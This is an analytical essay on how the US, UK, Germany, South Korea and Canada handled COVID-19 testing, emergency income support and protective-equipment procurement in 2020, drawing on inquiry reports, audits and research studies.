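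The CDC was responsible for the fault and for shipping the kits unchecked. But the faulty kit stopped most of the country from testing only because no other test was authorised, for which the FDA was partly responsible. The FDA knew in January and February that many private developers were interested in making tests. Almost no one could get a test, even though each agency could describe its own task as nearly done. The inspector general found no federal plan for replacing the CDC's test if it failed, and noted that the FDA could not prevent a repeat on its own.

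### South Korea and Germany

South Korea gave its first emergency approval to a commercial test in early February, at almost the same time as the FDA authorised the CDC's test, but the two countries approached private industry very differently. In late January, when South Korea had only a handful of cases, its health officials called a meeting with test manufacturers, told them the country needed a test quickly and promised fast approval. One company had approval about a week later, and others soon followed. By the end of February the country was testing thousands of people a day, some of them at drive-through sites.

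South Korea could approve COVID-19 test kits quickly in 2020 because of a change it made after its 2015 MERS outbreak. A traveller had brought the virus into the country, and it spread through hospitals while there were too few tests. The government then created a legal route for approving test kits in an emergency, so in 2020 officials already had the power they needed and companies knew what to expect.

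Germany prepared less deliberately. A team at the Charité hospital in Berlin designed one of the world's first tests, and the World Health Organization published the method in mid-January. Germany already had many university, hospital and commercial laboratories that ran PCR tests routinely, and they could adopt the published method without waiting for a central agency to make a kit or approve their version. If one laboratory had received faulty chemicals, the others could have carried on.

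Making a test in one place can create a single point of failure, but using many suppliers makes quality more variable. South Korea and Germany accepted some of that variation in exchange for earlier and wider testing. They also differed from the United States and Britain in ways such as contact tracing and hospital capacity, so testing does not fully explain their lower death rates in the first wave. The comparison does show that wide testing by early March was feasible with the science of the time.

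Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry*, written by barristers who took part in the hearings of Britain's public inquiry, draws the same comparison and says the British government missed many chances to learn from the two countries' more effective systems.

### Britain's January test

Public Health England, then the national public health agency, developed a test in January without problems like the CDC's, but had limited laboratory capacity to run it. In 2019 public health and hospital laboratories could together run around 1,000 diagnostic tests a day, and coronavirus testing in England began in a single laboratory, according to evidence submitted to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

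Further evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry gives the daily capacity in March 2020:

| Date | Tests a day |
|---|---|
| 8 March | 2,100 |
| Mid-March | About 5,000 |
| 27 March | 10,949 |

Testing capacity grew fivefold in 19 days, doubling about every eight days, which would be remarkably fast in ordinary administration. Cases were doubling about every three days for much of that time, so laboratories fell further behind as they expanded.

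British officials rationed the tests they had, and from March they gave priority to groups such as hospital patients and frontline health workers. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's hearing transcript *27 June 2024* (2024) records that on 12 March the government moved from trying to contain the virus to trying to delay its spread. It told people with certain symptoms to stay at home for seven days, and most of them never found out whether they had the virus.

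With 5,000 tests a day, giving hospitals priority was a reasonable choice. The harmful delay came in January and February, when the government had a working test and could have enlisted more laboratories. The Inquiry's Module 7 report of November 2026 also attributes the problem to laboratory capacity. Hits Radio reported that the pause in community testing left ministers short of information on both the symptoms and the spread of the disease.

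The same shortage may explain delays that governments attributed to a lack of scientific evidence. *Covid group receive “most disappointing report to date”* (McNicholls Vale, 2026) describes how a group of bereaved families in Wales responded to the Module 7 report. The group pointed out that Wales began routinely testing care home residents and staff without symptoms on 16 May 2020, later than any other part of the United Kingdom. The Welsh Government had said that it lacked scientific or clinical evidence for doing so earlier. According to the group, the report does not support that explanation and points to a lack of resources and preparation. The group was still disappointed because the report did not examine what this meant for the Welsh ministers' decisions.

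### NHS Test and Trace

In late March and early April the British government set up a National Testing Programme to find almost everything mass testing needs: kits and their components, laboratories, test sites, transport and software to return results. It drew on universities and private companies as well as public laboratories. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, set a target of 100,000 tests a day by the end of April. He announced that the country had met it, but the total included tens of thousands of kits that the programme had posted and not yet received back.

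In late May the programme became part of NHS Test and Trace, a new body that also traced the contacts of people who tested positive in England. The government set aside £37 billion for its first two years. It spent less than that, but still tens of billions of pounds.

Tests reduce infections only if people act on the results. Suppose a system finds half of all infected people, reaches 80% of their contacts in time, and half of those contacts stay at home. The system then keeps only 20% of all infected people's contacts at home (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5). Doubling the share who stay at home would help as much as finding every infected person. The Inquiry found that people who had to isolate received too little financial and practical help. For someone without sick pay, a positive result could mean losing a week's wages, which was a reason not to take the test. The tracing apps introduced from September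 2020 were hard to use for people without suitable phones or digital skills.

It is hard to say how many infections the spending prevented. The Association of Directors of Public Health, which represents local public health leaders, said that poor access to up-to-date data had made it very difficult to monitor what any measure achieved locally (De Souza, 2026, *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*). An error that lost thousands of English case records that autumn made tracing even harder.

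The Inquiry made nine recommendations, including a single UK-wide system for testing, tracing and isolation with reliable financial support. The directors welcomed the idea but wanted local government to help design it, with roles agreed beforehand and data available down to postcode level. The Welsh families thought it would have large consequences for the devolved governments, which run their own health services. Experience abroad gives the directors some support. Germany did well with many laboratories, while the American response depended on one agency's kit. A national plan can avoid that weakness if it settles in advance who pays, who shares data and which outside laboratories take part, and keeps the testing decentralised.

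### Antibody tests and home tests

The FDA made two further decisions about tests that turned out badly, one too permissive and the other too cautious.

An antibody test checks the blood for signs of a past infection and can't reliably diagnose a current one. The FDA wanted its limited staff to concentrate on diagnostic tests, so on 16 March 2020 it let developers sell antibody tests without an emergency use authorization (EUA) if they had checked the test themselves, notified the agency and supplied suitable information with the test. By the end of April, 164 commercially made antibody tests were on the market under this policy, the HHS Office of Inspector General found, and some were poor.

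Even a fairly good antibody test was likely to mislead people at that stage. Suppose 5% of the population has had the virus, and a test correctly identifies 95% of people who have had it and 95% of those who have not. Among 1,000 people, it gives about 48 correct positive results and about 48 false ones, so half of those who test positive have never been infected. Some of them may take risks because they think they are immune.

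On 4 May, after seven weeks, the FDA corrected its policy and required commercial manufacturers of antibody tests to apply for an emergency use authorization within ten business days of notifying the agency. The FDA had been right that diagnostic tests were more urgent. But it could have saved staff time by keeping antibody tests off the market until it could review them, and few patients would have been worse off.

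The FDA was cautious about authorising home tests. In November 2020 it authorised the first test that people could do entirely at home, but only on prescription. It authorised the first without a prescription in December. Cheap home tests became common in American pharmacies only during 2021, after RADx, a federal research programme, helped pay for their development.

The agency had reasons to hesitate, because home tests looked inferior when judged as a replacement for a doctor's test. Most cheap home tests detect the virus's proteins without first copying its genetic material, as PCR does, so they miss more infections. People might also use the swab wrongly, trust a false negative or fail to report a positive result.

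The protein test took an hour or less, while a PCR result could take up to a week, by which time many infected people had already passed on the virus. The protein test was also most likely to detect people carrying a lot of virus, who tend to be the most infectious. People could repeat it every few days to catch infections that the first test had missed. For slowing an epidemic, a less sensitive test that gives an answer within an hour may be more useful than a very accurate one that takes days. The FDA had designed its standards mainly for diagnosing individual patients and gave little weight to this benefit.

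The antibody policy was easier to correct because people could compare the tests on sale and complain about the bad ones. Nobody could identify the infections that a home test would have caught in the summer of 2020, so there was less pressure on the FDA to move faster.

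## March and April 2020: income support through old systems and new ones

President Donald Trump signed the CARES Act, the main American relief law of the pandemic, on 27 March 2020, two weeks after declaring a national emergency. The Senate had passed the $2.2 trillion package 96 to 0, according to Reuters' *Aging tech means raises for some Americans who lose jobs* (2020). Testing was still too scarce to show how far the virus had spread, but the economic damage was already visible in claims for unemployment benefits. More than three million people had filed in one week, over four times the previous record, set in 1982.

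Getting the money to people took longer, and the delay depended on the programme. The tax agency sent the first direct payments to households 14 days after the law passed, while states took an average of 38 days to make their first payment to self-employed people who had lost their work. *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the country eventually spent around $800 billion on payments to households, $680 billion on extra unemployment benefits and $800 billion on loans to small businesses. Each programme was roughly as large as the federal stimulus of 2009.

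### Stimulus payments from tax records

Congress gave most adults $1,200, plus $500 for each qualifying child. The first payments from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, reached bank accounts on 10 April, according to its *A message from the Commissioner*. The Congressional Research Service's *Delivery of Economic Impact Payments (EIPs)* (2020) reports that the IRS took about ten weeks to start similar payments in 2008. By 2020 the IRS's workforce was 20% smaller, and the pandemic had closed more than 90% of its buildings.

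The IRS could pay people quickly because most didn't have to apply. Anyone who had filed a tax return for 2019 or 2018 had already reported their income and children, and many had provided bank details for refunds. The agency also paid people who filed no return but received Social Security or certain other federal benefits. By 31 May it had issued 160.4 million payments worth $269 billion, three-quarters of them by direct deposit. The agency's inspector general, TIGTA, found that about 98% of the payments issued by 21 May were for the correct amount.

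Estimates of how quickly the money arrived differ. Using linked tax and census records, the Census Bureau's *Joint Federal Research Found That More Than 90% of Potentially Eligible Individuals* (2023) reports that 55% of recipients got their payment in the first week and 95% within six weeks. The Financial Health Network (2021), which studies household finances, estimated that 45% of payments went out in the first wave and that it took almost four months to distribute 90%. The IRS's counts fit the faster estimate better, since it issued 157 million payments in the first six weeks and only about three million more in the next ten days.

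But the Census Bureau's 95% excludes people who never received a payment. The researchers estimated that 92% of potentially eligible people were eventually paid, so about 87% were paid within six weeks (0.92 × 0.95). The rest were disproportionately people the IRS could not find. An estimated 12 million people had incomes too low to require a tax return and received none of the benefits that would have put them on another federal list. They had to register for the payment, mainly online, while many public libraries were closed.

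In a survey in mid-to-late May, four in ten adults under 65 with incomes at or below the poverty line did not report receiving a payment, according to the Tax Policy Center's *The IRS Delivered Economic Impact Payments In Record Time*. Among other potentially eligible adults, 78% said they had been paid. The IRS had given priority to people on lower incomes, and the Census Bureau found that lower-income recipients were paid earlier than richer ones. How long a poor household waited depended heavily on whether the government already had its details.

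In September, more than five months after the first payments, the IRS announced that it was writing to almost nine million possible non-filers. GAO's *Stimulus Checks* (2022) lists others who were likely to have trouble getting their money on time, including homeless people, first-time filers and families with mixed immigration status. In May 2021 TIGTA identified another group of perhaps 10 million potentially eligible people, but the IRS had no further plans to contact them.

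The IRS became even faster with practice at paying people already on its lists. After Congress approved a second round of payments in December 2020, 77% went out in the first wave and 90% in less than three weeks, according to the Financial Health Network.

### Why every unemployed American got an extra $600

American states run their own unemployment insurance. Most states replace about half of a worker's previous wages up to a weekly limit, and the average benefit in late 2019 was $378 a week. In March 2020, the lawmakers negotiating the CARES Act wanted to replace workers' full wages so that people could afford to stay at home. The obvious method was to pay everyone a larger share of their previous wages, but many states' computer systems could not easily do this.

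Congress therefore added the same $600 a week to every claimant's benefit until the end of July. Most Senate Republicans, 47 of them, voted to cap the total at a person's previous earnings. States said a cap would take six to eight months to set up, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Helping Unemployed Americans* (2020). The House Budget Committee Democrats wrote that a flat amount had been more feasible than having outdated state systems calculate each worker's lost wages. The parties disagreed about the supplement but gave the same technical reason for the flat amount, though both relied on what the state agencies had told them.

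The $600 weekly federal supplement roughly filled the gap between the average wage and the average state benefit, so it gave low-wage workers more than they had earned. In a state that replaced half of previous earnings, someone who had earned $1,200 a week would receive $600 from the state and $600 from the federal government, matching their old pay. Someone who had earned $500 would receive $250 plus $600, or 170% of their old pay. University of Chicago researchers estimated that 68% of eligible unemployed workers would receive more than they had lost, and that the median worker would get 134% of previous earnings.

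Critics worried that this would discourage people from returning to work. That was partly the intention during a lockdown, but the objection became stronger as businesses reopened. In June the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of legislation, expected that extending the supplement for six months would probably reduce employment in the second half of 2020.

### Three benefits and more than fifty administrations

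The supplement was one of three new unemployment programmes in the CARES Act. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance covered people who could not normally claim, such as the self-employed, gig workers and those with too short a work history. Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation extended benefits by up to 13 weeks for people who had used up their ordinary entitlement.

Within two days of the CARES Act's passage, 53 of the 59 states and territories had signed agreements to run three of its unemployment programs, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021). On average, they took 25 days to start paying the $600 supplement, 38 days to start paying Pandemic Unemployment Assistance and 50 days to start paying the extra weeks of benefits.

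Pandemic Unemployment Assistance was the hardest to build. For ordinary claims, states can check the wages that employers report every quarter, but they had no such records for self-employed workers such as drivers and hairdressers. They had to set up a new application process and largely accept what applicants told them, while federal officials were still clarifying who qualified. One state received an initial grant of about $350,000 to set up the programme and spent well over $4 million.

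The extra 13 weeks of benefits were the slowest programme to start, though they should have been easier because states already had records of everyone who could claim them. The Labor Department issued its instructions for the $600 supplement on 4 April and for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance on 5 April, but not for the extra weeks until 10 April. States may also have put this programme last because newly unemployed workers would not need it for months, although it was just as urgent for people whose benefits had already run out.

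Most people could still be waiting after their state made its first payment. The Labor Department's usual standard requires states without a waiting week to pay 87% of new claimants within 21 days. It did not formally apply to the temporary programmes, but auditors tested 12 states against it. For Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, nine states missed the standard and the other three could not supply usable data. Only Illinois met it for the $600 supplement, and only Illinois and New York met it for the extra weeks of benefits.

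Nationwide, states were paying 14% of all claims by the end of March and 47% by the end of April, according to The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank. They added 11.3 million recipients in April alone, but more than half of claims remained unpaid. The auditors cite news reports of people who waited weeks or months, including a man who had lost his home and car by the time his money arrived.

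### Business loans through banks

The CARES Act also created the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to small businesses so that they would keep their staff. No federal agency could process millions of these loans, so Congress let banks make them, and the federal Small Business Administration guaranteed repayment.

A firm with fewer than 500 employees could usually borrow up to ten weeks of payroll costs, with a maximum of $10 million. The government would cancel the debt if the firm spent enough of the money on wages and kept its employment and pay near their earlier levels. To qualify, a firm only had to state that COVID-19 had substantially affected it.

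Banks began taking loan applications on 3 April, a week after the law passed, and the first $350 billion ran out within two weeks. Congress added $320 billion on 24 April. Nearly every firm that borrowed in 2020 had done so by July, and Autor and colleagues estimate that the programme reached firms employing 94% of small-business workers.

The banks' existing systems also affected who got money first. When demand exceeded what they could process, banks appear to have favoured their own customers, so larger firms tended to receive loans before smaller ones. The order mattered because studies found that loans that arrived even slightly earlier had a bigger effect on employment.

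### What the loans bought

Almost every small firm took a loan, so there were few similar firms without one to compare them with. Autor and colleagues instead used payroll records to compare companies just below the 500-employee limit with companies just above it. Employment in the two groups fell together until the programme began. About a month later it had fallen by roughly 4% less in the eligible group, and the gap had disappeared by September. After adjusting for firms that did not borrow and extending the result to the whole programme, they estimated that the 2020 loans saved 1.98 million job-years (a job-year is one person's job for a year). The loans totalled $510 billion, or about $258,000 per job-year.

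This method may understate the benefit to very small firms, which had less cash to survive on. The researchers therefore also compared firms with fewer than 50 employees that borrowed early with similar firms that borrowed later. Five weeks after approval, the early borrowers had about 12% higher employment. Including this larger effect raised the estimate to 3.0 million job-years and lowered the cost to about $169,000 per job-year.

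Pay and benefits for a saved job averaged only about $58,200 a year. On these estimates, between 23% and 34% of the money went to wages that workers would otherwise have lost. The rest went to business owners, shareholders, creditors and suppliers. Even on the higher estimate of wages saved, households in the top fifth of the income distribution received 72% of the benefit, about $366 billion, while the bottom fifth received $13 billion.

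Autor and colleagues nevertheless defend Congress's decision to put speed first. In 2021 Congress offered second loans only to firms that had lost significant revenue, and the researchers found no sign that these better-targeted loans raised employment, perhaps because the recovery was already well under way. They attribute the programme's poor targeting to a lack of administrative systems. Other rich countries could direct support to firms in trouble because they already had ways to monitor working hours and top up pay, whereas the United States could reach small firms quickly only by paying nearly all of them.

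This argument is convincing for March and April 2020, but weak administration did not force two decisions that Congress made later. In June, after most of the loans had gone out, Congress loosened the conditions for cancelling them. It later let firms take tax deductions for expenses they had paid with the loans, at an estimated cost of $100 billion.

The government also had a second chance to target the money, because firms had to apply to have their loans cancelled. It could have paid first and later sought repayment from firms whose revenue had not fallen. Checking millions of claims would have required staff and records, and fear of repayment might have deterred firms that needed help. In April 2020 businesses and banks were already confused about whether the loans would be cancelled. But a clear rule based on lost revenue would probably have saved a lot of money without delaying the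 first payments.

### Furlough in Britain and short-time work in Germany

Britain announced its Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme, known as furlough, on 20 March 2020. Employers could put staff on temporary leave and claim 80% of their wages, up to £2,500 a month for each person. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, opened the scheme on 20 April and paid 99.5% of claims within six working days, according to the National Audit Office's *Implementing employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020).

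Furlough was a new scheme built on an existing database. British employers already reported each worker's pay to HMRC every time they ran their payroll. HMRC could therefore restrict claims to employees who had appeared in its records before the scheme began, which made it hard to claim for invented staff. It also had experienced IT suppliers under contract. Its staff built the claims system in four weeks, compared with about 18 months for a typical major IT project.

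The government had to create other parts of the scheme. The Treasury had no plan for supporting wages in a pandemic, so it drew on its plans for financial rescues, early policy work on wage subsidies and lessons from countries such as Germany. HMRC normally collected taxes, so it needed authority to pay the grants. The Coronavirus Act 2020 let the Treasury temporarily give it such duties, as a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry explains. HMRC did not receive powers to recover overpayments until July.

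Germany had to change much less. Under its long-standing short-time work scheme, *Kurzarbeit*, a company in difficulty reduces its employees' hours instead of dismissing them. The company pays workers 60% of their lost take-home pay, or 67% for parents, on their normal payday and reclaims the money from the Federal Employment Agency. On 13 March, a week before Britain announced furlough, the German parliament passed a law that made it easier for companies to qualify. Employers already knew the procedure, and the agency had used it on a large scale after the 2008 financial crisis.

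The National Audit Office asked 20 other national audit institutions about similar schemes. Most countries had set theirs up faster than Britain, and almost all of those had existing arrangements they could adapt.

Britain's payroll records covered only employees, so the government announced a separate scheme for the self-employed on 26 March. The scheme relied on annual tax returns and opened on 13 May, two weeks earlier than planned but 48 days after the announcement. HMRC paid 97.5% of those claims within six working days.

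Up to 2.9 million people could not use either scheme, for two different reasons:

- About 1.6 million self-employed people did not meet rules that ministers had chosen, such as a limit of £50,000 on annual trading profits.
- The other 1.3 million fell outside because HMRC lacked the data to check their claims. They included about 0.7 million company directors who paid themselves partly in dividends, 0.4 million short-term contractors between jobs and 0.2 million newly self-employed people who had not yet filed a tax return.

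The directors could still claim for any salary in the payroll records, but HMRC could not tell dividends paid by their own companies apart from other investment income. More newly self-employed people could have been left out if the lockdown had come later in the year, because the annual deadline for tax returns had passed in January.

Britain's furlough scheme eventually covered 11.7 million jobs and cost £70 billion, the BBC's *Covid inquiry hears impact on firms and staff* reports. Unemployment stayed at around 4% through the first months, when the scheme was supporting almost a third of eligible workers. The National Audit Office's *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* found that the furlough and self-employment schemes had prevented millions of job losses, but that billions of pounds had gone to people whose incomes rose during the pandemic. Tax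 records did not solve this targeting problem, because annual returns could show what a self-employed person used to earn but not whether they had lost work that spring.

### Canada paid first and checked later

Canada already had unemployment insurance, but the government doubted that the system could process the sudden rise in claims. On 25 March, Parliament approved a temporary replacement, the Canada Emergency Response Benefit, which opened for applications on 6 April. It paid C$2,000 for each four-week period. Applicants only had to declare that they had lost work because of COVID-19 and had earned at least C$5,000 in 2019 or in the 12 months before applying. Most applicants who chose direct deposit received the money within a few days.

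Canada's benefit, like the American $600 supplement, was a flat amount that nobody had to calculate from past wages. In Canada the flat amount was the whole payment, and employees and self-employed people used the same application. The American supplement was added to an ordinary state benefit, so claimants had to get through their state's system before receiving it.

The Canadian government postponed most of its eligibility checks until after it had paid. Late in 2020 the tax agency wrote to more than 400,000 recipients whose eligibility it could not confirm. Many were self-employed and had not understood whether the C$5,000 income requirement meant income before or after business expenses. The form, which had taken less than two weeks to launch, was ambiguous on this point. In February 2021, about ten months after the launch, the government let those who had qualified on their income before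 expenses keep the money if they met the other conditions.

### Did existing machinery make the difference?

The American and British programmes show how poorly the age of a system predicts its speed.

| Programme | Main records or system | Days to first payment or opening | Performance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stimulus payments | Tax returns and benefit records | 14 | 95% of recipients paid within six weeks | IRS; Census Bureau |
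| US $600 supplement | State unemployment systems | 25 on average | 1 of 12 sampled states met the 21-day standard | Department of Labor Office of Inspector General |
| US Pandemic Unemployment Assistance | New state programmes | 38 on average | None of 12 showed that they met it | Department of Labor Office of Inspector General |
| US extra weeks of benefits | State unemployment systems | 50 on average | 2 of 12 met it | Department of Labor Office of Inspector General |
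| British furlough | Payroll records | 31 | 99.5% of claims paid within six working days | National Audit Office |
| British self-employment grants | Annual tax returns | 48 | 97.5% of claims paid within six working days | National Audit Office |

The American figures start from the day the CARES Act passed, and the British figures from the day ministers announced each scheme. The British figures run only until applications opened, so the first payments came slightly later.

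State unemployment offices had staff, laws, wage records and payment systems before the crisis, and many still failed. Old computers are the usual explanation. Some state systems dated back to the 1970s, according to GAO, and 28 states still used COBOL, a programming language from 1959, for unemployment benefits. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) compared these states with the other 22. After the emergency began, the share of claims delayed by more than 70 days rose by 2.1 percentage points more in the COBOL states, and credit and debit card spending fell by 2.8 percentage points more.

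COBOL states were more likely to vote Democratic and were more cautious about the virus, so their spending could have fallen for reasons unrelated to their computer systems. Navarrete adjusted for the 2016 Republican vote and for COVID-19 cases and deaths, but these adjustments can't rule out every other difference between the states. Before the pandemic, the old systems had a smaller share of very late claims than the modern ones. Their weakness appeared only when claims surged and the rules changed.

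Some modern systems failed too. Fortune (2020) reported that Florida had finished modernising, yet its online portal crashed and the state resorted to paper applications. Florida took 33 days to make its first payment under Pandemic Unemployment Assistance and Nevada, which had also modernised, took 60, while Kentucky took six days with an old system.

The Labor Department's auditors found that states with modernised systems started Pandemic Unemployment Assistance an average of eight days sooner than states still planning to modernise. Much of the difference in their state-by-state figures comes from the US Virgin Islands, which took 101 days. Without it the gap is about five days, whereas start times among the modernised states alone ranged from three to 60 days. Modernised states were no faster at starting the $600 supplement.

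The date of a state's first payment is also a poor guide to how long most people waited. Kentucky started paying early but later opened temporary offices to help people with unresolved claims. Navarrete's measure of very late claims better reflects claimants' experience, and by that measure modern systems did help.

The volume of work also helps explain the contrast with the IRS. Americans filed over 57 million new unemployment claims in the 18 weeks to 1 August 2020, a weekly rate about fifteen times that of 2019. Staff had to examine many of these claims individually. Wisconsin rejected more than 250,000 claims in 2020, up from between 50,000 and 100,000 in earlier years, and the unit that handled rejected claims grew from 16 people to 140. The IRS already dealt with most of the people it had to pay, and its computers could calculate most payments without anyone reviewing an application.

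Existing systems sped up payments when they held the right information and could handle the number of cases. US state unemployment systems held the information for ordinary claims but could not process so many at once. Canada avoided that bottleneck by creating a new benefit with rules simple enough to administer quickly, and began taking applications 12 days after its parliament approved it.

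## Spring 2020: buying protective equipment in a global shortage

Britain could pay furloughed workers quickly because it needed only payroll records and bank transfers. Personal protective equipment (PPE), such as masks, gowns, aprons and gloves, had to come from factories, usually on another continent, when every government wanted the same goods. Ministers put almost no limit on spending, but some nurses still improvised aprons from bin bags that spring, and Britain ended up with far more PPE than it could use. Hallett's *Module 5 Report* (2026), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's study of pandemic buying, found that Britain's four governments spent about £14.9 billion on PPE and wasted almost £10 billion of it.

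### Why money was not enough

China made 40% to 60% of the world's coveralls, masks, aprons and eye protection. Malaysia and Thailand made 85% of the world's medical gloves, because the rubber comes from nearby. In January and February 2020, China kept more of its output for its own hospitals and bought extra abroad. Other producing countries then restricted exports too. Buyers could outbid each other for existing shipments, but higher bids could not immediately add factories. The prices of Chinese exports rose by 32% for some types of protective equipment and by more than 1,200% for others.

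Buyers also struggled to tell good equipment from bad. Travel restrictions kept them out of Chinese factories, and people without training could mistake forged safety certificates for real ones. Once the goods reached England, workers had to break up pallets and send the contents to about 58,000 places, including care homes and GP surgeries. Before the pandemic, the central supply system had served only the 226 trusts that run England's hospitals and other NHS services, and had provided about half of their PPE.

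### The stockpile and the standby contracts

Britain had built a national stockpile after the swine flu pandemic of 2009–10. Planners designed it to supply only hospital staff treating patients with symptoms during a 15-week wave of influenza. They expected care homes and GPs to buy their own equipment. But people without symptoms can spread COVID-19, and the first wave lasted about six months.

Much of the stock was also missing or out of date. In June 2019 expert advisers recommended buying 20 million gowns. The responsible board discussed this in October but did not start buying until February 2020. In October 2019 England had less than a quarter of its target quantity of aprons and gloves. Officials expected only 1.3 million of the 3.8 million masks it held in January 2020 to be usable by April. On 19 March the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, calculated that aprons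 and some types of mask would run out in less than two weeks. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, had learned the details only in February.

The government had arranged for suppliers to top up the stockpile in an emergency. Supply Chain Coordination Ltd, the state-owned company that buys for English hospitals, activated these contracts on 31 January, well before most of Europe saw the danger, but the suppliers could not deliver. Officials had checked every six months that each supplier was ready, but checking suppliers individually is little use when many of them depend on the same few countries and fail together. The company had no backup plan because the health department had not asked for one.

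Unlike the payroll system behind furlough, Britain's existing PPE system had neither the information nor the capacity for the job.

### Eight steps and 25,000 offers

In March the health department set up a new buying organisation, the PPE Cell. On 21 March one of its leaders started work and heard that his team should buy as much as it could because people were dying. The department agreed its first pandemic contract for PPE the next day.

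Decisions to spend were fast, but processing the offers was slow. Each offer went through eight steps, each handled by a different team, and no team could start until the previous one had finished. Dividing the work this way let hundreds of inexperienced officials start quickly, since each had to learn only one task. But waiting for each step to finish meant that good offers took weeks to process, in a market where officials generally wrote off any offer more than two weeks old. The team buying in China and the team buying from middlemen also sometimes competed for the same goods and drove up the price.

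On 23 March, Cabinet Office officials warned the health department not to appeal to the public for PPE until it had a way to sort the replies. Hancock made the appeal on 10 April. He still defends it, arguing that any extra supply was worth having. In about 15 weeks, the Cell received some 25,000 offers from 15,000 suppliers. On one day in May, officials were assessing more than 6,000 offers and close to awarding three contracts.

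A narrower search worked better. Paul Deighton, a member of the House of Lords who took charge of domestic production in April, looked for companies that already used similar materials or methods, such as plastic bag makers that could switch to aprons. One team then guided each company through all eight steps. The first aprons arrived 25 days after the programme's team formed, and that winter British factories met 82% of the country's demand for PPE, although none of them made gloves. Hallett found that the programme could have begun up to six weeks earlier. The rest of the Cell did not switch to teams for each type of product until July, after the worst of the shortage.

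Officials also saved time by checking less before they bought. Under emergency rules, the average approval time for masks fell from about 12 weeks to about two. But the goods still had to pass inspection before nurses could wear them, and on 9 April about 4.5 million items were waiting for clearance at the main distribution centre. By December only 42% of the 30 billion items the government held or was expecting had passed inspection. Postponing checks brought goods into the country sooner but often left them in storage. Vaccine regulators instead saved time by starting their checks early.

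Hallett nevertheless credits the buyers with eventually getting equipment at the speed and scale the crisis demanded. Between March and June 2020, the health department and Supply Chain Coordination Ltd bought more than 38 billion items. But she also found that the lack of planning had delayed supplies that staff desperately needed, and some people worked through March and April without them.

### The High Priority Lane

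With thousands of offers waiting, people with contacts in government took theirs to ministers, MPs and senior officials, who then kept asking the PPE Cell for news. In March Emily Lawson, a director of the health service in England, decided to send the most promising of these offers to a separate mailbox. It became the High Priority Lane, also known as the VIP lane, and ran until May. Officials hoped it would stop the constant enquiries from disrupting everyone else's work.

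A supplier in the lane could expect a first response within about 24 hours and had its own caseworker, who helped it improve an incomplete offer. After the initial sorting, its offer went through the same eight steps as other suppliers' offers. The results below come from Hallett's figures.

| | High Priority Lane | Other offers |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers offering PPE | 430 | 15,194 |
| Suppliers awarded contracts | 54 (12.6%) | 160 (1.1%) |
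| Contracts awarded | 117 | 257 |
| Share made directly with manufacturers | 11% | 28% |
| Contracts with a confirmed quality problem | 21 (18%) | 19 (7%) |

Suppliers in the lane were about 12 times as likely as other suppliers to win a contract. Hallett gives 13 times, apparently because she used rounded percentages. This gap does not prove favouritism, since a lane for better offers should have a higher success rate, and two managers told the Inquiry that its offers were larger and more credible. But better offers should also have led to better contracts, and more of the lane's contracts had quality problems. Their average prices were also higher, although the price data are incomplete and the lane's contracts may have come earlier, when everyone was paying more.

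The officials had assumed that a supplier was reliable if they trusted the person who referred it. Nearly two-thirds of the referrers who gave evidence on this point had not checked the companies they recommended. Of the 36 people who referred successful offers, 15 had a connection with the governing Conservative Party. Labour and Liberal Democrat MPs also referred suppliers, but none of the 36 had a link to either party.

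In 2022 the High Court ruled that the UK government's high priority lane for protective equipment suppliers was unlawful because it broke the duty to treat offers equally. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026) blamed the lane on a lack of readiness rather than bad intentions. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, concluded that suppliers in the lane had received favourable treatment, but she found no evidence of cronyism or corruption by ministers or officials in the final decisions on contracts.

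The UK Anti-Corruption Coalition (2026), an alliance of campaign groups, agreed with the Inquiry's findings but objected that almost nobody had been held to account. The government had taken only one supplier to court. The coalition overstated its case in claiming that the high-priority lane relied solely on referrals from ruling-party politicians, since opposition MPs used it too. Its objection that the lane continued after the first few weeks was stronger, because haste was a weaker excuse by then.

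The finding on corruption is also incomplete because the Inquiry has withheld its chapter on PPE Medpro, a company that reached the lane through a Conservative peer. *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026) explains that the Inquiry did so to protect possible criminal proceedings. The health department rejected all £122 million worth of surgical gowns the company supplied, according to *Covid Inquiry* (2026) in the trade publication Civil Service World.

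Groups representing bereaved families had complained for years that well-connected companies profited while the people caring for their relatives went without protection, and a finding about officials' motives does not resolve that complaint.

### How a shortage became a surplus

In March 2020 nobody knew how much PPE English hospitals had or how fast they were using it. Most hospitals relied on spreadsheets and estimates. The government's buyers took the safest course and assumed the hospitals had none. The buyers generally did not record delivery dates. Until May the Cell could not track its own shipments, and soldiers telephoned suppliers to find out what was coming.

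These conditions produce the bullwhip effect, in which a change in demand causes larger and larger changes in orders further up the supply chain. Suppose a hospital uses 100 boxes of gowns a week, wants 400 in reserve and waits four weeks for each delivery. An outbreak doubles its use for four weeks. Every week the buyer orders enough to replace what staff used and refill the reserve, but forgets the boxes already on their way.

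| Week | Boxes used | Boxes delivered | Reserve at end of week | Boxes ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| 4 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 600 |
| 5 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| 6 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 0 |
| 7 | 100 | 500 | 900 | 0 |
| 8 | 100 | 600 | 1,400 | 0 |

The hospital's weekly orders rose sixfold, from 100 boxes of protective equipment to 600, although its use only doubled. Its reserve ran out in week 4. By week 8 it had 1,000 boxes too many, enough for ten weeks of normal use, with another 300 due in week 9. Of the excess, 600 boxes came from ordering repeatedly to fill the same gap, which better tracking would have prevented, and 400 came from not knowing when the outbreak would end.

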